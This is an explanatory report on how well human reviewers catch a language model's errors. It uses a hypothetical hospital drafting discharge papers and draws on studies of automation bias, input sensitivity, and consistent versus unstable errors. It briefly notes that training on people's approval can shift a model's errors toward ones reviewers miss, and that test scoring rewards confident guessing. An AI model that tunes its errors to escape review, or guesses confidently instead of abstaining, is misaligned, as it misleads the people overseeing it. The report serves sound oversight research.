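# When a Human Reviewer Can Catch an AI Model's Errors

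## What a reviewer is asked to do

Human review is a safeguard in which a person checks an AI model's output before it takes effect. For example, a doctor reads and signs a letter that a model drafted, or a caseworker confirms a model's assessment of a benefit claim. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", but the phrase covers much more than checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to anyone who takes part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace it to three fields: aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the consequential act; and machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training.

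A reviewer accepts, changes or rejects a model's output before it takes effect. Someone who monitors a system watches for problems as it runs, and the system carries on unless she steps in. The safety driver in Uber's self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, had that job in March 2018, but she was watching a television show on her phone when the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, recounts the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An auditor examines outputs after they have taken effect, often in bulk, so his findings can only help later cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in radiology between the radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient and the system designer who looks for a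 decline in the model's performance across many patients.

When a reviewer must approve a model's output, nothing happens until she acts. This is often safer than monitoring, but the records don't show how much of the output a clinician read before approving it.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft its discharge papers, which tell a patient and the family doctor what happened on the ward, which drugs to take and what to follow up. Clinicians check 10,000 of these drafts before they go out, and 300 contain a consequential error, such as a wrong dose or a blood test that nobody is told to repeat. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians' role as changing from decision-maker to AI reviewer, with the clinician as "the final filter".

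### Counting what gets through

Three rates describe how well the filter works. The error rate, e, is the share of the model's outputs that contain a consequential error: 3% in the hospital. The catch rate, c, is the share of those erroneous outputs that the reviewer finds and corrects. Noticing is not enough, so a clinician who replaces one wrong dose with another has caught nothing. The wrong override rate, h, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. For N outputs, the number still wrong after review is

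**N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h]**

where e(1 − c) stands for the model's errors that the reviewer misses and (1 − e)h for the errors that the reviewer adds.

Suppose the clinicians catch 43% of the errors and never spoil a correct draft, so h is zero. Then 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.57 = 171 wrong papers leave the hospital with a clinician's signature on them. The review is well worth doing because it removes about 130 errors, but it misses more than half. In practice h is rarely zero, and even a small value can matter because it applies to the 9,700 correct drafts.

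Halving the model's error rate to 1.5% would leave about 86 wrong papers, and so would raising the reviewer's catch rate to 71.5%. But a change in one rate may affect the other. AHRQ warns that people tend to monitor highly reliable automated systems poorly, because vigilance fades when there is seldom anything to find. If the error rate halved but the catch rate fell to 20%, 120 wrong papers would go out, and much of the gain from the better model would be lost.

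The hospital's managers also cannot calculate the catch rate from their own records, which show how many drafts the clinicians changed but not how many they should have changed. A falling number of corrections could mean that the model has improved or that the clinicians are tired.

### What a catch requires

To catch an error, a reviewer needs some sign of it, either in the draft or in something else she can look at. She needs the means to check it, which for a discharge paper means the patient's chart and drug list and the knowledge to read them. She also needs enough time and attention, and the authority to reject any error she finds. If any one of these is missing, the error can get through, so the scarcest one limits the catch rate. If 100 of the hospital's 300 errors leave no sign anywhere a clinician can look, the catch rate cannot exceed 67%.

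The EDPS similarly argues that organisations that count on people to correct a flawed system are assuming that the defects will be obvious and that the operators will have "the time, tools, and authority" to intervene. Its cases show that they often do not. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sometimes proposed unsafe ones. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors at the employment offices were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

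A reviewer can also lose authority in practice when no rule forbids overruling the system. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. She believes, correctly, that the system diagnoses better than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% likelihood for one condition, the symptoms broadly fit, and she starts the treatment, which turns out to be dangerous for the condition the patient actually has. She was free to decide otherwise, but Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling the system may feel to her much like overruling a senior colleague on the phone.

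*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) divides the conditions for effective oversight differently, into causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation and what to do about it), self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is close to authority, and it rules out "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. Self-control includes the ability to stay focused on a dull task. Fitting intentions means that the overseer actually wants to reduce the risk, which it may be unwise to take for granted, even with clinicians. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, the staff responsible for validating the notices passed many without proper review, according to the EDPS, because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Such targets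 can reduce both the time for careful review and the motivation to do it, and it is hard to tell from outside which caused the failure.

### Why a wrong draft reads like a right one

Signs of error are unusually hard to find in a language model's writing. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words are likely to follow which, and it writes by producing a likely continuation piece by piece. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the original training rewards continuations for being plausible, not for being true. When the model has no answer to draw on, the most probable continuation is still a fluent and confident-looking sentence.

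Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work out which errors to expect. A model that has processed enough text seldom misspells, because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern from which to work out a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their analysis predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. It gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format.

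Further training could in principle teach a model to abstain. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing, since most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers who tune their models to such tests will tend to get models that guess.

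The clinician can therefore tell very little about whether the dose is right from grammar and tone, which readers often use to spot careless work. People still rely on these cues. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several anonymised models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues, and wrong but well-formed answers passed as credible. The researchers also changed the scoring instrument between rounds, so density may not be the whole cause. It is also an open question whether fluent prose makes people defer to a machine more than they otherwise would. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

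### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, and people showed it long before machines could write prose. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, takes its formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who describe automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and accepting a machine's output is usually a good one when the machine is reliable.

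The idea came out of aviation research, but the worry behind it is older and owes much to industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, including the job of watching the automation. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Their skills also fade with disuse, so a former expert who has spent years watching may be a novice again when he has to take over. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because the operator must judge whether the computer is doing the job properly, even though the computer is there because it does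 the job better. She considered this the most serious irony.

Only some of this applies to the hospital. Bainbridge was writing about people who watch a running plant and may have to act within minutes. A clinician with a discharge paper can usually stop and look something up, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. The remark about logs still applies very well, and so does her demand that automatic systems fail in obvious ways, which a fluent but wrong draft does not do.

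Sixteen years later Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing the same task with and without a machine's help. They sat 80 students at a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and they had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do; the other half had only the instruments. The experimenters told both groups that the instruments were always right, and warned the aided group that the aid was not. Over 100 events the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, gives the average scores:

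| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | no instructions given |
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for the unaided students, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. They still did better overall because the aid was right 88% of the time. An organisation that looked only at the total would have called the aid a success, with some justification.

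The experiment is useful because the students had so much in their favour. The true reading was on the same screen, they knew it was always correct, and they were free to ignore the aid. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds, which was evidently long enough to notice, since students without the aid missed almost nothing. That leaves attention as the explanation for the aided students' errors. These students had not overrated the aid either. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Those who made more errors tended to say, though, that the aid let them offload responsibility.

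Their catch rate on wrong instructions works out at 35%, but that figure should not be assumed to hold in a hospital, because the participants were students earning course credit, with one hand on a joystick. Professional pilots also deferred to a wrong message in simulated flights described by Aviation Today (2000). The cockpit display reported an engine fire that did not exist. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Clinical experiments have since found the same deference among radiologists.

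Skitka and colleagues distinguished two kinds of error. Following a wrong prompt is an error of commission, and missing something the machine failed to flag is an error of omission. Because both terms describe what the person did, this report uses separate terms for faults in the draft. Wrong content is something false in the draft, and missing content is something that should be there but is not. A clinician who signs a draft with the wrong dose makes an error of commission. If she signs a draft that leaves out a penicillin allergy, she makes an error of omission.

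The two kinds of error can respond differently to the same remedy. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs. Adding a second person didn't reduce either kind of error, nor did printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students that they must verify every one. Students who were taught how people come to make both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the teaching made no difference to how they handled events that the aid had failed to announce. Students who are on guard can check an instruction against the gauge, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid gives no instruction.

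## Testing how a model's errors vary with its input

A language model's errors follow human difficulty much more loosely than a junior doctor's do. A junior doctor who can manage a patient with kidney failure and fourteen drugs will seldom make a mistake with a healthy patient going home after a hernia repair, so a clinician checking that doctor's drafts can skim the simple cases and save time for the hard ones. This approach is less reliable for a model's drafts. The model's errors can also depend on details that have no bearing on the answer, such as the order of the notes or a typing error. The clinician can't see these patterns in a single draft, but the hospital can learn a lot about them by testing the model beforehand.

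### Why easy cases are not safe cases

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical text tasks, such as alphabetically listing the drugs prescribed to a patient whose history also named several he could not take. They rated every question by how hard people expected it to be. The models did worse on harder questions, so difficulty was some guide to where they would fail, but there was almost no level at which errors were rare enough to ignore. GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor mainly on the medium and hard questions. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but get it right when the user typed the same sum with a plus sign.

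Zhou and colleagues also asked people to mark the models' answers as right or wrong. The participants accepted too many wrong answers at nearly every level of difficulty, including on easy questions, where reliable checking would have made the models' errors matter less. The exceptions were easy sums and many of the anagrams, which anyone can check quickly. Most of the participants were not experts, so a clinician reading about her own patient should do better.

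People also form expectations from what they have already seen a model do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples. In each, a participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise the estimate. In one case, people saw Llama-2-70B correctly identify who was playing which position on a soccer team after some swaps. They became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, but it failed.

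The researchers used these examples to build a statistical model of how people revise their expectations, then used it to compare eight language models. GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best if they were willing to use a model that seemed more likely right than wrong, but worst if they required 99% confidence. The gap at 99% was tiny (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best of the eight, on a scale from 0 to 1), so it is weak evidence that better models mislead people more. It does suggest that a clinician who has read fifty good drafts probably overestimates how much they tell her about the next one.

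### How 2026 models do on easy questions

Models have improved greatly since then. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026 by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tested whether the problem had gone away by putting 544 questions to 18 models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, clause order or layout but require the same skill. The team kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved the original, which typically took them about a minute. They then ran each question six times through each model.

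On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, the share of families in which a model would answer all four versions correctly on each of four tries. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%, and the weakest of the 18 reached 19%.

The team chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so neither figure is an error rate for everyday work. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, and they still made errors on these questions.

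Human difficulty predicted model errors less well here than in the 2024 study. Across 19 categories of question, models tended to do worse where people did better. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people and hard for models. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. More reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. The team wrote the questions to trip models up, so the reversal may not hold for ordinary documents. Still, a hospital whose model reads scanned drug charts should test the model on those charts first, even if its clinicians find them the easiest part of the file.

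In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that made this one different. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle after someone had changed the key condition. A clinical equivalent would be recommending the standard dose for a patient who needs a lower one because of reduced kidney function.

Asking the model which cases are hard does not solve the problem either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a red herring to problems from a graduate economics exam. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, with the largest drop on problems the models had rated as easy. The models could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest had little to do with how often they succeeded.

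### Details that should not matter

Input sensitivity is the degree to which a model's answer changes with irrelevant details. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) measured it on messages from patients in *The Medium is the Message*. They first removed cases where gender mattered medically, then changed the messages in nine ways, including adding typing errors, extra spaces or capital letters, making the tone more anxious or dramatic, and changing the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised each patient. The researchers recorded whether the advice was to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

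A model can also give different answers to the same message, because it usually picks its words partly at random. The researchers therefore ran the original messages several times and measured how much more often the advice changed when a message was edited. Averaged over the nine kinds of edit, the advice about managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often than it did between reruns of the original messages. Extra spaces alone added 6 points, and the dramatic tone added 13.

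One objection is that rewriting may have changed the messages' medical meaning. A language model did some of the rewriting, and a patient who sounds more distressed might need to be seen sooner. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by the same lead author, answers much of this objection. It collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. It then compared accuracy on only the cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same before and after the rewriting. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than a point on these cases, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, lost only 1.3 points, but it was the least accurate of the five models on the full set of original messages.

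The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the first, irrelevant changes made the models more likely to recommend that patients who needed care stay at home. In the second, the models recommended too much care, often more so after the rewriting. A hospital therefore can't assume that an unstable model will err on the side of caution.

None of these models is close to the best of late 2026, and other recent results are mixed. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, found that adding repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant evidence changed between 8.3% and 31.7% of a model's diagnoses. The range fell to between 1.1% and 3.8% when the same models ran inside a harness, a program that manages how a model works through a case. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), brand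 names, abbreviations and lower-case typing changed a system's accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but a typing error in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. Input sensitivity evidently depends on the software around the model and on the particular change, so a published figure for one system is weak evidence about another.

Greater ability doesn't remove the problem by itself. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on sets of slightly different prompts (the inputs a user gives a model). On one type of instruction, GPT-5 was right 96% of the time, but its score fell to 88% when it had to get every prompt in a set right. Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. For agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring consistency between runs and robustness to changed conditions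 separately from capability. Both have improved more slowly than accuracy, according to Kelly and colleagues' summary. This matters to the hospital if its system looks up test results and drug lists before writing the draft, because an error in the lookup can carry into the draft.

### Running the test

Suppose the hospital takes 200 past discharges for which senior clinicians have agreed on the right drugs, doses and follow-up. It then chooses changes to the input that should not affect any of these. The best changes are ones that already occur on the wards, such as notes in a different order, a generic drug name in place of a brand name, an abbreviation spelled out, an irrelevant nursing entry, or a page pasted in with broken line spacing.

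Some of these changes seem harmless but matter clinically. Reordering the notes may hide which dose is the latest, and two brands of the same drug may release it at different speeds. The hospital can use the method of *Sense and Sensitivity* and give the two versions to different clinicians. If their decisions differ, the change is a bad test, or at least needs further checking.

The testers must also decide which parts of the output count as the answer. A model will rarely write the same discharge paper twice word for word, and most differences in phrasing are harmless, so it makes more sense to compare the drugs, doses and follow-up instructions.

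They then run every case several times unchanged and several times with each change. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer differs between two runs. Suppose 8 of the 200 cases (4%) flip between two unchanged runs, and 22 (11%) flip between an unchanged run and a run with the irrelevant nursing entry. The entry then accounts for about 7 percentage points, and the other 4 come from the model's ordinary randomness, which the hospital would wrongly attribute to the entry if it had not repeated the unchanged runs.

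The hospital needs to measure the flip rate as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone can hide such changes. If five drafts go from right to wrong and another five go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although ten patients would have received different papers. For this reason, *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) measures individual decisions as well as average accuracy when it relabels and reorders the possible diagnoses. The flip rate alone doesn't show how much accuracy changes, because a flip can replace one wrong answer with another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two small models had nearly the same flip rate, about 19.5%, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other 8.

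Finding no flips in a small sample is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true flip rate is 3%, a test of 100 cases will still show no flips about one time in twenty.

### Unstable and consistent errors

After the runs, the testers can sort the model's errors into consistent ones, which come back every time, and unstable ones, which often disappear when someone runs the model again or rewords the input. Two models with the same accuracy can differ completely in which kind they make.

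If two models are each right 96% of the time, their errors can still differ in how easy they are to find when each model is run five times on every case. The first model's errors are independent, meaning that each run has the same 4% chance of going wrong whatever happened on the others, so all five runs will be right in 0.96⁵, or 82%, of cases. The second model always fails on the same cases, so all five runs will be right in 96%. The second model is more dependable in most cases, but its errors are much harder to find. Over 10,000 cases, the first model will give at least one wrong answer in about 1,800. In nearly all of those, it will also give at least one right answer, so the disagreement is a warning, and taking the majority answer would leave only about six cases wrong. The second model gives five identical answers every time, including in the 400 cases where it is wrong.

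Real models fall between these extremes. Across their 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall on the strict score to questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest to questions it sometimes got right. The mix varies widely by model. The last column below shows how often each model would have been right four times in a row if its errors had been independent.

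| Model in *Humanity's First Exam* | Right on one try | Right on all four tries at the same question | All four, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 22.3% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra failed a question, it nearly always failed it again. Four tries gave at least one right answer on 97.9% of questions, hardly more than a single try did, so rerunning the model would have exposed almost none of its errors.

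Changing the question revealed much more than rerunning it. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on just one version and solved the other three on every run. The variants in this exam don't always share the same right answer, so this is not quite the hospital's test. But it suggests that rewording the input will reveal errors that reruns miss, especially with the strongest models.

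Whether an error counts as consistent also depends on the number of runs. An error that occurs in 90% of runs has a 59% chance of appearing in all of them if there are five, and a 21% chance if there are 15. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) reran trivia and science questions 15 times with the same wording. Among open models of different sizes, they found that unstable errors were much rarer in larger models, while consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. These models were from 2024, but GPT-6.2 Astra's results fit the same pattern.

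Tan and colleagues then tried to detect the errors by measuring how much a model's reruns disagreed. They scored detection by how often a wrong answer ranked as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detection scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on unstable errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent errors, about as well as guessing or worse. Scores below 0.5 are possible because a model may repeat a consistent error more reliably than many of its correct answers.

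If half of the hospital's 300 errors were unstable, disagreement between runs could direct clinicians to many of those 150 drafts for review. The other 150 errors would recur in every run, so a clinician who reran one of the drafts containing them for reassurance would become more confident in an incorrect draft.

### Errors the test cannot find

The hospital can count consistent errors on the 200 test cases because its clinicians have already agreed on the right answers, but it has no agreed answers in daily work. If the model always leaves out the repeat blood test that a certain drug requires, its flip rate for patients on that drug is zero, even though every one of their papers is wrong. To find such an error, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the model, such as the chart, a prescribing guideline or a pharmacist.

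Checking with a different model may help a reviewer catch errors, though how much is uncertain. In Tan and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently. Kelly and colleagues found more overlap in one family of spatial puzzles, where 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version and the other three versions caused few failures.

The test also covers only the changes that somebody thought of. A hospital that has tried typing errors and reordered notes still doesn't know how the model responds when two patients' results end up in one file, or when a new laboratory system reports potassium in a different layout. The best source of new test cases is the clinicians' corrections. Whenever a clinician catches a consequential error, someone can look for what was unusual about the input and add that feature to the next round of tests,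 which the hospital will need to run anyway when the supplier updates the model.

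## Sorting errors by what it takes to see them

Two errors can be equally dangerous to a patient but take a clinician very different amounts of work to find. If a draft gives a discharge date that falls before the admission date, she only has to read it. If it gives a plausible but wrong dose, she has to open the drug chart. If it leaves out an allergy, she has to think of looking for one without any cue in the draft. A single catch rate lumps these errors together, so a hospital should first sort them by what a reviewer must do to see them.

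### Five grades of error

The table grades errors by the quickest check that would reveal them. The times are assumptions for the invented hospital, where writing a discharge paper without the model takes 20 minutes.

| Grade | Example in a discharge paper | What reveals it | Extra time per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident on reading | The patient leaves two days before he arrives | Reading the draft with attention | 1 minute |
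| Found in one source | 50 mg of a drug in place of 5 mg | Comparing each drug with the chart | 3 minutes |
| Missing content | No mention of a penicillin allergy | Going through the record for anything the paper should contain | 8 minutes |
| Found only by redoing the work | A wrong explanation of the patient's kidney injury, built from correct facts | Weighing the test results afresh | 20 minutes |
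| Beyond the reviewer | A wrong reading of a rare genetic result | Nothing the reviewer has or knows | No amount is enough |

Ten thousand papers take 167 hours at one minute each and 3,333 hours at 20 minutes each, and the longer time is about a year of full-time work for two clinicians.

An error's grade depends partly on who is reviewing. A doctor who treated the patient may spot a wrong diagnosis immediately, while a colleague signing papers at the weekend would have to check the record to find it. The mix of grades also depends on the model, and training a model on people's approval can shift its errors towards the ones people miss.

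### What clinicians corrected in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial from October 2026 that measured what clinicians changed in real drafts. The trial randomised 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department into two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge papers from standard templates. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a clinician then checked. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

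The clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly (27%). With so few errors of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%, but they do not overlap. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because errors in the same draft are not independent.

The clinician could have caught both kinds of error by checking the child's record, so the effort of looking it up doesn't explain the gap. A likelier explanation is that only one kind gave her a reason to check. A doctor who has just seen a child will probably notice if the draft includes an examination she never carried out. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that she or a colleague did write. Suppose the notes read "BS normal", meaning bowel sounds, and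 the draft turns this into "blood sugar normal". Blood sugar is a common test and the ambiguous abbreviation is gone, so she will find the error only if she compares the draft with the notes.

None of the discrepancies left in the 117 final records was seriously consequential. Some clinicians may therefore have noticed a wrong expansion and judged it too trivial to fix. If so, 27% understates how often they would catch dangerous ones. But the absence of serious errors is only weakly reassuring. If 1.7% of AI-drafted papers went out with a consequential error, as in the invented hospital, there would still be a 37% chance that a trial with 58 AI-drafted papers had no such errors.

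The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but these edits don't necessarily show careful checking, because people edit for many reasons. In the interviews behind *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described removing informal wording and repetition to make the notes look professional. Edits like these can leave an error such as the wrong blood test in place. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians also often revise names, doses and test details, all of which are easy to compare with a source.

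### Why review worked better on dictated notes

Older evidence seems much more encouraging. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes that physicians at two US health systems dictated in 2016. Most of the improvement came before a physician reviewed the text.

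| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's transcription | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist's edit | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut the number of errors by 91%, and the physicians then cut the remaining errors by 49%. The second figure is not a fair measure of the physicians' skill, because the transcriptionists had already fixed the obvious mistakes and left them the harder ones. But it is closer than the headline figure to what a hospital could expect from clinicians who sign drafts between other duties.

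It helped the transcriptionists that editing was their whole job and that they had the recording, a single source that contained the right words. Many of the errors were also obvious on reading, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" in place of "serial", but others were not. The software inserted "no" into a sentence reporting an obstructed bile duct, which reversed its meaning but left it readable. In another note it dropped "PRN" (as needed) from a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and the omission remained after both reviews. A language model writes plausible sentences, so its drafts will contain few errors like "cereal" and a larger share like the missing "PRN".

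Physicians sometimes sign notes that still contain obvious errors. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the physician to fill in. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues found these marks in 16 of the 217 signed notes, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant. A hospital can therefore use an error's grade to work out what a check would require, but not to predict whether anyone will do the check.

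### Missing content

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted invented and missing content in AI-written notes. They used 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations and 18 set-ups, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors examined each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

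The doctors found invented content in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%) and rated 84 of these as major. The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), of which 286 were major. The two percentages have different denominators, so comparing errors per note is more useful. There was about one major invention for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three. Inventions were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were 3.4 times as many major omissions.

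The doctors' method also gives an idea of how much work each check takes. To find invented content, they looked in the transcript for support for each sentence in the note, which averaged 29 sentences. To find missing content, they had to go through the transcript, which averaged 110 sentences, nearly four times as many, and check whether the note included the information from each relevant one. A hospital record is usually much longer than the transcript of one consultation.

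Commercial products show the same imbalance. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested five systems that listen to a consultation and write the note. Rates of missing content ranged from 13.3% to 34.1%, and rates of wrong content ranged from 0.9% to 6.9%.

A developer can make some omissions easier to see. When Asgari and colleagues revised their instructions to the model, major omissions across 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, and major inventions from 4 to 1. One of the changes told the model to write "unknown" when the transcript lacked a piece of information. A clinician who sees "Allergies: unknown" has a reason to check, which she would not have if the heading were missing. But when the model had to extract a list of facts and write the note from that list, major omissions rose to 47 and major inventions to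 25. The overall rates average good and bad set-ups, so they are not reliable estimates for a particular hospital's system.

### Citations that a search can check

Court filings provide the best-known example of errors that one look-up would find. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the number had passed 2,000 by November 2026. Williams (2026) puts it at more than 2,293 in *From Process to Evidence*.

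The database contains only fabrications that somebody noticed, so we can't calculate a catch rate from it. Most involve people representing themselves, who may not know where to look up a case. But professionals make the same mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor who cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court in England, apparently after an AI answer appeared in her internet search. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output.

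Some invented citations also get past the people whose job is to scrutinise court filings. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order that relied on nonexistent cases. Academic reviewers miss them too. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a figure that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computing conferences, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Checking that a reference exists takes a minute, but reviewers may skip it if they assume that someone else has done it.

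Confirming that a source exists is also only the first part of checking a citation. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) divides verifying a medical answer into three steps. The physician checks that the references exist and contain the information claimed, then that the model has interpreted them correctly, and finally that its conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. Ashoo considers the first step straightforward and the second time-consuming, and doubts that anyone has time for the third, though a recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is accurate.

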